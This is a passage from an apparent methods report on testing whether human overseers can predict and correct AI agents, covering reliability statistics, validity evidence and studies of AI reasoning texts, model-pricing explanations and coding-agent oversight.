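Features need consistent definitions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, from level 0 to level 5 and above. The rubrics cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge, how unusual the question is, and how much material it contains. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, and the ratings helped predict which questions other language models would answer correctly, including questions from new tasks.

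The rubrics describe what it takes to solve a task, which is only part of what it takes to predict an AI, but two of their distinctions, length and guessability, would also be useful in a prediction test. An item can be hard just because it is long, and a rater who overlooks a date in a three-page complaint may still understand the agent well. An item can also be easy because its options give the answer away. Testers can record each item's length and guessability and check whether these explain the difficulties better than the agent's behavior does. If they do, the test probably measures careful reading more than understanding of the agent.

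### Language models as pilot raters

Language models could answer draft items at little cost before any people do. Two studies of math tests suggest that the models can help rank items by difficulty but are poor substitutes for a varied group of people.

Liu and colleagues had six language models each answer 20 college algebra questions 150 times and compared the results with college students' answers. The students' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.98 logits. Across repeated runs of a single model, the standard deviation was between 0.29 and 0.58, so the runs resembled a class of students with similar abilities.

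Difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from the students' answers, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4 and about zero for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 ranked the items almost as well as a subsample of 50 students, but its estimates were typically off by 1.9 logits, compared with 0.55 for the 50 students. An error of 1.9 logits is too large for a test whose difficulties span about 4 logits. Combining 50 students with simulated respondents chosen to resemble them improved the ranking slightly but increased the typical error to 0.71 logits.

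The problem persists in more recent models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) tested eight setups of newer models on 15 fraction problems that 536 students had also answered. When asked only to answer like a typical student, seven of the eight setups produced abilities with a standard deviation below 0.45, compared with 1 for the students. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a standard deviation of 0.96 but gave only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, while the students gave 267.

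The researchers then gave each simulated student a profile listing which of five skills the student had mastered, such as borrowing from a whole number. With skills assigned at random, the spread of abilities widened for seven of the eight setups. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with its reasoning mode on, the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulties rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and the typical error fell from 6.3 logits to 1.3. Matching the mix of profiles to the real students reduced the error to 0.9, but this required data from the students the simulation was meant to replace. For a smaller Qwen model, however, the rank correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.42 with randomly assigned skills.

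A tester could write similar profiles for the refund agent. One simulated rater might know only the policy, another might also know that the agent refuses large claims, and a third might know that it forgives slightly late returns. If every simulated rater gets an item right, the item is probably too easy. If the rater who knows about large claims does no better on the $400 item than the one who knows only the policy, the item may be badly worded.

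However, these profiles contain only beliefs the tester has thought of, and real raters will have others. Language models were also poor substitutes for people in the experiment with seven kinds of change. Simulated raters can help reduce 200 draft items to 80, but the item difficulties used to score people should come from people's answers.

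## Checking that scores are reliable

Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between raters, is a ratio of two variances:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A rater's true score is the average they would get over many equivalent tests. The observed score is the true score plus error. Suppose scores on the refund test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so their variance is 100. If true scores have a variance of 64, error accounts for the other 36, and reliability is 0.64.

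The standard error of measurement, which is the typical error in one person's score, equals the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). Here that is 10 × √0.36 = 6 points, so a rater who scores 75% could plausibly have a true score from 63% to 87%. This formula gives everyone the same standard error, whereas the standard errors from item response theory vary with ability.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If the shop gives the same test only to experienced clerks, whose true scores have a variance of just 16, the error variance is still about 36 and reliability falls to 0.31. A tester should therefore estimate reliability in a group like the one the test is for. Hedge and colleagues list the usual labels: 0.4 is moderate, 0.6 is good, and 0.8 is excellent or good enough for clinical use.

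### Consistency within one sitting

Nobody can observe true scores, but a tester can check whether different items rank raters in the same way. The usual statistic for right-or-wrong items is KR-20, the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²)

Here k is the number of items, p is the share of raters who got an item right, and s² is the variance of raters' total number of right answers. If success on one item is unrelated to success on the others, s² equals the sum of the p(1 − p) terms and KR-20 is zero. If the same raters tend to do well on many items, totals vary more and KR-20 rises. Cronbach's alpha extends the formula to items with other kinds of scores, such as Brier penalties.

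KR-21 is a shortcut that treats all items as equally difficult. It needs only the number of items, the mean number of right answers (M) and the standard deviation (s):

KR-21 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − M(k − M) / (k × s²))

KR-21, an estimate of reliability, can be calculated from the number of items, the mean and the standard deviation. This makes it useful for judging published studies, which often report little more than a mean and a standard deviation. When items differ in difficulty, KR-21 is lower than KR-20. On a 40-item test with a mean of 28, KR-21 is 0.68 if the standard deviation is 5 items but only 0.07 if it is 3.

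*Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* (Metsämuuronen, 2022) explains that statistics such as alpha tend to underestimate reliability, in extreme cases by 0.4 to 0.6. The problem is worst in tests with very easy or very hard items. Alpha may therefore underestimate the reliability of a refund test with many policy-following items that nearly everyone gets right.

Counterfactual items made from the same original request make alpha too high, because a mistake that carries over from one variant to the next shows up in alpha as a real difference in ability. To avoid this, the tester can split the test into halves, keeping all variants of a request in the same half, and correlate raters' scores on the two halves.

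That correlation is the reliability of a half-length test. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to the full length:

new reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and n is how many times longer the new test is. If the halves correlate at 0.5, the full test has a reliability of 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, proved that for long tests the formula holds approximately even when items measure several abilities, as long as the tester draws them at random from one large pool, although textbooks often warn that it requires interchangeable items. In his simulations, however, the formula overestimated reliability when the starting test was short and measured several abilities.

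### Testing the same people again

A rater who slept badly may do worse on every item in a sitting, and no comparison of items within that sitting can reveal it. The tester has to bring raters back. Hedge and colleagues did this with tasks such as the Stroop task, three weeks apart, and calculated an intraclass correlation:

retest reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

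If every rater scores five points higher the second time, an ordinary correlation doesn't change, but this statistic falls because it counts the difference between sessions. The shift doesn't affect a ranking, but it does affect a comparison with a fixed pass mark, so the tester has to decide whether it matters.

Retest scores on prediction tests are hard to interpret because people's ability to predict the system can change between sittings. If some clerks work with the refund agent in the meantime and others are on vacation, their ranking may change even though the test measured them accurately both times. The tester should keep the interval short, use new items of similar difficulty so that raters can't rely on memory, and check that nobody has updated the agent. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, a study of more than 250 people tested over several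 days, found that reliability rose with the number of trials, but that stable scores may require more than one session.

### Separating the sources of error

Alpha and retesting each give a single estimate of error, but they cover different sources of it. Generalizability theory estimates each source separately, then uses those estimates to calculate how reliable other test designs would be. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who measure brain and body signals, gives formulas that cover people, items and occasions. For a prediction test, the analysis also needs to include variation between runs, because the target model may behave differently each time it runs.

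Suppose a pilot of the refund test gives these invented variances for a single right-or-wrong answer:

| Source | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raters (P) | 0.010 | Ana understands the agent better than Ben |
| Rater and occasion (PO) | 0.002 | Ana is tired on Monday |
| Rater and item (PI) | 0.100 | Ben happens to have seen a request like this one |
| Rater and run (PR) | 0.040 | The agent's decision varies, and the run in the answer key happened to match Ben's guess |
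| Everything else (E) | 0.050 | Ana clicks the wrong button |

If raters answer the same i items on each of o occasions, and the tester scores each item against r runs of the agent, then:

reliability = P / (P + PO/o + PI/i + PR/(i × r) + E/(i × o))

| Design | Answers per rater | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, one sitting, one run per item | 40 | 0.60 |
| 40 items, one sitting, 20 runs per item | 40 | 0.63 |
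| The same 40 items at two sittings, one run per item | 80 | 0.66 |
| 80 items, one sitting, one run per item | 80 | 0.70 |
| 40 new items at each of two sittings, one run per item | 80 | 0.75 |

With these variances, the best use of 80 answers is to spread them over two sittings with different items. The last design divides PI, PR and E by all 80 items. Extra runs help less, but they take none of the raters' time. Adding items to a single sitting could never raise reliability above 0.010 / 0.012 = 0.83, because Ana would be tired for all of them.

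Alpha for the first design would be about 0.72 instead of 0.60, because with only one sitting, Ana's tiredness looks like low ability. Rocha and colleagues call a source of error like this a hidden facet. The study includes only one occasion, so it can't separate the occasion's effect from real differences between people.

The formula leaves out differences in item difficulty because a hard set of items lowers everyone's score without changing the ranking. If raters get different items, or the shop compares scores with a fixed pass mark, differences in difficulty also count as error. Rocha and colleagues call the resulting figure a dependability coefficient.

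Researchers already use the same method to measure AI systems. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses it to decide whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) calculates how much a model's ranking of outcomes changes with the instrument used to measure its preferences. A tester could treat item format the same way to find out whether raters who do well on forward items also do well on counterfactual ones. If raters write free-text predictions, the people or models grading those predictions are another source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

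All of these estimates are imprecise when too few people take the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) combined several safety benchmarks into one score and estimated its reliability from only five AI models. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anything from completely unreliable to very reliable. A shop that estimated reliability from its six overseers would get an estimate about as imprecise.

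### Why gains are harder to measure than scores

Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the standard formula for the reliability of a difference between two scores, such as the simulatability gain:

reliability of the gain = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and c is the correlation between them. The formula assumes that the two scores are equally spread out and that their errors are independent.

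Suppose raters answer 40 refund items without explanations and another 40 with them. Each score has a reliability of 0.80, and the two correlate at 0.70 because people who predict well without explanations mostly predict well with them. The reliability of the gain, which is the difference between the two scores, is then (0.80 + 0.80 − 1.40) / (2 − 1.40) = 0.33. It is this low because subtracting removes most of the real differences between raters, which both scores share, but keeps the errors from both. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the gain's reliability to 0.80 would take eight times as many items, or 320 in each condition.

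Hedge and colleagues' data show the same pattern in the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols around it. In their first study, retest reliability was 0.74 for response times when the surrounding arrows matched and 0.66 when they conflicted, but only 0.40 for the difference. The difference had the smallest error of the three measures (15 ms, against 24 and 32 ms), but it was the least reliable because people differed much less in how much the conflict slowed them than in their overall speed. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports a larger drop in the Stroop task, from above 0.90 for the response times to between 0.02 and 0.25 for scores based on the differences between them.

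Gain scores can be reliable. If the correlation in the refund example were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the gain's reliability would be 0.60. Mohiyeddini notes that gains can be measured well when both scores are reliable and people differ a lot in how much they change. This could happen with a training course that teaches some clerks a lot and others nothing. But if an explanation helps every rater by the same amount, the gain's reliability is zero.

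If both rounds use the same items, as they did for Hase and Bansal's 32 students, a rater who guesses right the first time may repeat the guess. The errors are then no longer independent, and the formula needs a correction. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) describes this problem in physics education and cites Cronbach and Furby's advice that researchers interested in gains would usually do better to ask their question another way. An employer could instead measure how accurately each overseer predicts the agent with the information they will have at work. If that information includes explanations, the relevant score is the one with explanations.

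### The AI narrative test

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and people often read those steps as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps depend on which. Its AI narrative test resembles a counterfactual prediction test, but it changes the model's reasoning instead of the input.

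The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each solve 15 grade-school math problems, producing 30 reasoning texts. They treated each sentence as a step. To find out which earlier steps a target step depended on, they deleted one earlier step, left the others in place, and had the model write the target step again. They repeated this for every earlier step except the one immediately before the target. They ran the models at a temperature of zero on the same hardware so that only the deletion could make the new sentence differ.

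Another language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and set aside the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

Each item shows a problem, the reasoning up to the target step, and four earlier steps labeled A to D. Only one of the four changes the target step when deleted. As a hint, the item also shows how the target step would begin after that deletion. In one item, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might choose the step that restates the problem because it contains the number 60.

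Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered the same 50 items in random order. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each item. Those in the top half and top quarter earned a bonus. The mean score was 29.0%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the standard deviation was 8.6 percentage points. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

No background variable predicted who would do well. People with a science or technical background scored 28% and those without one scored 30%, while people with bachelor's degrees scored 28% and those with master's degrees scored 29%. Scores were not significantly related to how often people used AI or how well they expected to do. Spending longer on an item didn't help either.

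On 25 of the 50 items, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was correct 40% of the time. The abstract gives 42%, but 40% fits the number of items, since 10 correct out of 25 is 40% and 11 is 44%. People often agreed on the same wrong explanation of the model's reasoning. Caban warns of a similar problem with panels of graders, whose agreement shows only that they judge alike.

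The answer key also has a hidden facet, because it comes from a single run per deletion. Running at a temperature of zero makes the result repeatable but not necessarily typical. If a model was almost equally likely to continue in two ways, even deleting "Hmm" might switch it from one to the other. Running each version many times at an ordinary temperature would show which steps have a stable effect.

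### How reliable the narrative test is

Levy and colleagues conclude that the failure was universal and that even exceptional ability gives no advantage on this task. They don't report the reliability of the scores, but their summary figures are enough to estimate it. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the paper's rounded figures, not its raw data.

A mean of 29.0% on 50 items is 14.5 right answers, and a standard deviation of 8.6 points is 4.3 answers, so:

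KR-21 = 50/49 × (1 − (14.5 × 35.5) / (50 × 4.3²)) = 0.45

Slightly less than half of the variation in scores therefore reflects consistent differences between people. If all 80 participants had the same 29% chance on every item, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 6.4 points instead of 8.6. True scores have an estimated standard deviation of almost 6 points, which would put about two-thirds of people between 23% and 35%. Participants differed in ability even though their average score was close to chance. The best participant scored 48%, which someone guessing at random would match or beat about once in 2,700 attempts.

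The estimate is conservative because the items clearly differed in difficulty. If the share of people who got an item right had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across items, for example, KR-20 would be about 0.56. But some items came from the same reasoning text, which could raise the estimate. With only 80 people, sampling error alone gives a rough 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.61.

With a reliability of 0.45, the scores are too imprecise for decisions about individuals. The standard error of measurement is about 6.4 percentage points, so someone who scored 35% could plausibly have a true score from 22% to 48%. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 240 similar items, or three and a half hours at 52 seconds each. Across the interval for KR-21, the number of items needed ranges from 130 to 550.

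Low reliability also weakens the finding that background made no difference. Hedge and colleagues give the formula for how much error shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between experience with AI and skill at this task were 0.30, the researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.30 × √0.45 = 0.20, even with a perfect measure of experience. A study of 80 people would miss a correlation that small more than half the time. The data make a strong effect of background unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

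### Two target models in one score

Levy and colleagues found that people did much better on the items from DeepSeek-R1 than on those from Qwen3-32B. They split the items between the two models as evenly as they could but don't give the exact numbers. The calculations here assume a split of 24 and 26, which reproduces the overall mean of 29.0%.

| | DeepSeek-R1 items | Qwen3-32B items | All items |
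|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | about 24 | about 26 | 50 |
| Mean score | 37.8% | 20.9% | 29.0% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 16.6 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Standard deviation from luck alone (points) | 9.9 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| KR-21 | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

Nearly all the consistent differences between people come from the DeepSeek items. On the Qwen items, scores varied less than they would if everyone had the same chance on every item. That can happen when items differ in difficulty, and it means KR-21 is too low here. Still, there is no sign that the Qwen items distinguish between people. The mean score on these items, 20.9%, is clearly below the 25% that guessing would give, so participants' intuitions about Qwen's reasoning misled them.

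The standard deviations also reveal roughly how the two subscores are related. Each half contributes to the total in proportion to its number of items, so if r is the correlation between the subscores:

8.6² = (0.52 × 7.3)² + (0.48 × 16.6)² + 2r × (0.52 × 7.3) × (0.48 × 16.6)

This gives r = −0.07, or −0.14 if each model had exactly 25 items. With 80 people, either value is compatible with no correlation or a slightly positive one. People who did well on DeepSeek's reasoning apparently did no better than others on Qwen's. But the Qwen scores may contain too little real variation to correlate with anything, so this doesn't show that the two tasks require separate abilities.

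Combining the models in one score made the test much less efficient. By the same formula as before, a reliability of 0.80 would require about 47 items like the DeepSeek ones, compared with 240 of the mixed items. A score that covers only one target model is also easier to interpret.

### Consistent differences that may not be understanding

Even a reliability of 0.80 on the DeepSeek items wouldn't show that the high scorers understood DeepSeek's reasoning better, because they might just share a habit that happens to work on those items. The paper prints eight of the items on which at least half of the participants agreed. In five of the eight, the most popular answer was D, the last of the four marked steps and the one closest to the target. D was correct on three of the four DeepSeek items but only one of the four Qwen items.

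If D is also correct more often on the DeepSeek items in the rest of the test, people who tend to pick the nearest step would score consistently higher on those items without knowing anything about the model. On the Qwen items, picking the nearest step would work no better than guessing and might work worse, which fits the lack of a positive correlation between the subscores. But eight items chosen for high agreement are weak evidence. The researchers also balanced the position of the correct answer across the whole test, so a preference for D should have little effect on total scores. Such a preference would explain the difference between the two halves better than the reliability of the total.

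Levy and colleagues said they would release the anonymized answers. A researcher could then count how often each person chose D on the Qwen items and see whether that predicts their score on the DeepSeek items. They could also calculate KR-20 and the correlation between the subscores without relying on rounded figures. Anyone writing a similar test can prevent the problem by balancing the position of the correct answer separately for each target model and making sure the nearest step is correct no more often than the others.

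## Checking that the score reflects an overseer's understanding

People could score consistently on the narrative test by habitually picking the nearest step, without understanding the AI system. To rule out explanations like this, a tester needs evidence of validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American professional guidelines, list five sources of it. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) gathered evidence from four of these sources for a questionnaire completed by 382 students.

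Hossain and Nawmi treat validation as an argument that needs several kinds of evidence, not just one statistic. For the refund test, the argument has to support the claims that people with higher scores understand the agent better and will oversee it better.

| Source of evidence | What the refund test would have to show |
|---|---|
| Test content | The items cover the kinds of request and error that an overseer will meet |
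| Response processes | Raters make their predictions by thinking about the agent, and don't just apply the policy |
| Internal structure | The answers fit together in the way the scoring assumes |
| Relations to other variables | Scores differ from measures of other abilities and predict how well people oversee the agent |
| Consequences | Using the scores improves oversight and does no serious harm |

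### What the items cover and how the answers fit together

Evidence that a test covers the right content starts with a list of what it should cover. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) made such a list for a test of knowledge about generative AI. They collected 25 concepts from 19 documents, asked three researchers to check the coverage, and wrote 25 questions to match.

For the refund agent, the list should come from its actual errors. Suppose its 200 deviations in the sample of 2,000 requests are 110 refusals of large claims, 50 other wrongful refusals and 40 approvals of late returns. If every deviation in the test were a refusal of a large claim, the test would miss almost half of what goes wrong. The tester might also include extra items for rare errors that cost a lot.

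Jin and colleagues also asked 200 students who took the test whether it covered a broad range of concepts, and the average answer was 4.35 out of 5. This is weak evidence, because people can't easily notice that a test leaves out a topic they know nothing about. The shop should instead ask the staff who handle complaints about the agent.

To check the test's internal structure, the tester should say in advance how many abilities they expect it to measure, then compare that model with models that have more or fewer. Hossain and Nawmi expected four types of reliance on AI and compared models with one to five factors, the underlying traits that explain why some answers go together. The data supported five factors because one of the expected types split in two. Comparing models matters because more than one can fit. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*,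 found that a one-factor model and a six-factor model both fitted the data from their 51-item test well, with scores of 0.980 and 0.985 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

For the refund test, the tester would expect predicting deviations from policy and predicting policy-following cases to require separate abilities. If a single ability explained performance on both equally well, two subscores would be unnecessary.

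Items should also work the same way for different groups. If clerks from the clothing department do better on an item than equally able clerks from electronics, the item may depend on a word that only clothing staff use. Hossain and Nawmi checked for such differences by gender, field of study and whether the student's parents had been to college.

### How raters reach their answers

A think-aloud session, in which raters say what they are thinking as they answer, can show how they arrive at their predictions. Asking everyone for a one-sentence reason after each prediction takes less work. These example reasons are invented, and all concern the $400 coat request, which the agent refused.

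| Reason | Prediction | What the rater relied on |
|---|---|---|
| "It has a receipt and it's within 30 days." | Approve | The policy |
| "It approved the same coat at $40." | Approve | The agent's first decision |
| "Shops always find a way not to pay out that much." | Refuse | A belief about shops |
| "It refused most of the expensive claims I studied." | Refuse | The agent's behavior |

The second and third raters both answer correctly, but only the second has learned anything about the agent. If many correct answers come with reasons like the third rater's, the item partly measures cynicism about shops. The tester could replace it with a large claim that the agent approves, if there is one, so that raters who rely on that cynicism get it wrong.

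Two people should sort the raters' reasons without knowing their scores, and the tester should interview raters at every score level. Hossain and Nawmi chose 14 interviewees across the full range of scores, then compared what each score implied with what the student described doing. Interviewing only the highest-scoring raters in a prediction test would miss those who think hard about the agent but have learned something false about it.

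Raters may invent a sensible reason after guessing, and having to give reasons may make them think about the agent more than they otherwise would. A tester can therefore also look for task-solvers in the predictions themselves, by asking raters in a separate session what the policy requires for each request and counting how often their predictions match those answers. On the balanced set of 40 items, a rater who matches on 39 is almost certainly ignoring the agent, whatever reasons they give.

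The tester can get stronger evidence by training two groups of new raters on different versions of the agent, one that tends to refuse large claims and one that tends to refuse electronics. Both groups then predict decisions on the same requests. Raters who only apply the policy will make the same predictions whichever version they studied. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second predict that the agent will refuse the $400 coat, the 50-point difference must come from what they learned about the agent.

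### Telling predictive understanding apart from other abilities

A good score could also reflect knowledge of the refund policy, general reasoning ability or AI literacy (knowing how AI works and how to use it). To separate these, the tester can give the same people a test of each and see how the scores correlate. The simplest policy test uses the same requests as the prediction test but asks what the agent should do.

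The table gives invented correlations that would support the refund test. "Forward" and "Counterfactual" stand for accuracy on deviations, measured with forward and counterfactual items respectively.

| | Forward | Counterfactual | Policy knowledge | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.60 | | | |
| Policy knowledge | 0.25 | 0.30 | | |
| General reasoning | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
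| AI literacy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The two kinds of prediction item correlate more strongly with each other than with anything else, as they should if both measure understanding of the agent. The other correlations don't need to be zero, because people who reason well probably learn an agent's habits faster. The correlation with policy knowledge could be negative, since Yang and colleagues found that people predicted a classifier's errors less well when they were more familiar with the subject.

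Unreliable tests can make two abilities look more distinct than they are. Suppose scores on the forward items and the policy knowledge test correlated at 0.70, with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80. Even if both tests measured the same ability, their scores would correlate at only √(0.75 × 0.80) = 0.77. The correlation between true scores would be about 0.70 / 0.77 = 0.90, so the prediction test would measure little beyond policy knowledge.

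These comparisons need a fairly large sample. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.51, so the tester couldn't distinguish it from 0.30 or 0.50.

### Two tests of AI literacy

Jin and colleagues' test, the GLAT, has 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They started with 25 and dropped five that didn't separate stronger from weaker students. In a sample of 355 students, Cronbach's alpha was 0.80. The test was most precise for students somewhat below average and less precise for strong ones, so it would distinguish among a shop's clerks better than among its engineers.

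The GLAT needs updating before use. The expected answer to one question is that a language model is unlikely to summarize the latest market trends accurately in real time, because its training data stop at a certain date. That answer is out of date because some chatbots now search the web, and a rater who knows this would lose a point.

The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), by Markus and colleagues, has 51 multiple-choice questions. They narrowed these down from 107 after testing 514 German speakers recruited online. Alpha was 0.83, and the test was most precise for people slightly above average. The full test is in German and takes about 22 minutes. An 18-item short form still needs checking on a new sample.

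AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on 12 questions from two earlier knowledge tests. Some AICOS questions came from those same tests, which makes the correlation somewhat less impressive. AICOS scores correlated at only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy, so a tester who used a self-rating questionnaire in the correlation table would learn almost nothing about whether AI knowledge explains the prediction scores.

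Jin and colleagues also tested whether the GLAT predicts what people can do with an AI. They asked 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds to interpret charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then on new data with a chatbot's help. Students with higher GLAT scores did better with the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for how well they did without it, their skill at reading charts and their self-rated ability with ChatGPT. A GLAT score one standard deviation higher was associated with a task score 0.22 standard deviations higher. This result was only just significant (p = 0.04), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.43.

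The study's design is more useful here than its result. Jin and colleagues measured how well each student did alone, so they could ask what AI literacy added to the student's existing ability. A study of overseers needs the same kind of baseline.

### Ability with an AI and ability alone

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tested whether the ability to work with AI is separate from the ability to solve problems alone. They had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without a language model, and estimated both abilities using item response theory, which accounts for problem difficulty. They report in their summary that access to GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23.

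In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) report strong evidence that the two abilities are distinct, with a difference in predictive fit about five times its standard error. People also improved on problems that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

The experiment also measured perspective-taking, the ability to infer what someone else knows and adapt to it. People who were better at it did better with the AI but no better alone. Perspective-taking seems close to predictive understanding, since a person who can tell what an AI knows should be able to predict where it will go wrong.

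However, the experiment measured how well people and an AI performed together, and nobody had to predict the AI's answers. People who are good at taking another's perspective may write clearer requests, which would improve the AI's answers without helping anyone predict them. Collaboration also differs from oversight because a collaborator can rephrase a question and try again, while the refund agent's overseer sees decisions the agent has already made. The result makes it more plausible that a separate ability exists, but the same people would need to take a prediction test to show whether that ability is related to predicting an AI.

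### Better predictions, worse corrections

Besides knowing whether the score reflects understanding, an employer needs to know whether people with high scores catch more of the agent's errors. The most discouraging evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which describes four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online workers.

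Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. For some the model used two features of the apartment, and for others eight. The simpler formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave nearly the same price, so the groups differed in what they saw of the model but barely in the quality of its advice. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model moved on to 12 new ones. For each, they predicted the model's price, saw its actual answer, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

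People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model much better than the other groups. The published statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Those who saw the eight-feature formula predicted worst, even though they had the most information.

Predicting the model better didn't lead people to use it better. On ten ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it. But those who saw the two-feature formula didn't stay significantly closer to the model's price than those who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden (p = 0.5).

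The last two apartments tested whether people could correct a large mistake. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the two extra bathrooms. A sensible person would value it well below that. People who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't (p = 0.003). Based on the published statistics, the gap was about $37,000, or 0.2 standard deviations.

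The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. Seeing the model's formula did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price, but people who saw the formula made worse estimates of the actual price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one.

The later experiments tested possible reasons. The table gives results for the three-bathroom apartment, which appeared in all four.

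| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Effect of seeing a formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and didn't predict its output | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | People didn't predict the model's output, and half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning (p < 0.001), no significant difference with it (p = 0.996) |

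Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The formula may have given people so many numbers that they overlooked the odd mix of rooms. The warning's effect fits this explanation, since drawing attention to the rooms removed the difference. The other suggested cause is anchoring. In the first two experiments, people could see their own prediction of the model's output while they estimated the real price, so someone who had correctly predicted an output of $1.5 million had that figure in front of them. People who couldn't see the formula tended to assume that the model would account for the strange layout, so they predicted too low an output, which happened to be closer to a sensible price.

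Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody predicted the model's behavior. But it is still a concern for oversight, because an overseer who correctly expects the refund agent to refuse a $400 claim may find the refusal unsurprising and not question it.

### What the apartment experiments leave open

These results are strong evidence that a display which makes a model easier to predict will not necessarily help people correct it. They are weaker evidence on whether individuals who predict well make better overseers, because the experiments compared groups and the paper does not report whether people who predicted the model better were also better at correcting its mistakes. For example, the best predictors in the group that saw the two-feature formula could also have been the best at spotting the bathroom problem, even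 if the group as a whole did badly.

The researchers said they would release their data, so someone could check this. Each group in the first experiment had about 250 people, enough to detect a moderate correlation. But with only two unusual apartments, the measure of how well each person corrects mistakes would be unreliable, and the anchoring problem would make the correlation hard to interpret.

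The paper also gives a reason to favor prediction, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their understanding of the model to foresee where it would fail. They saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment around that flaw. The participants could have made the same inference, but nobody asked them to look for weaknesses.

### Overseeing a coding agent

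The apartment model was a simple formula that predated AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a more current form of oversight by asking 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and on the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

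In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. The researchers found that neither how participants felt nor what they did predicted success well.

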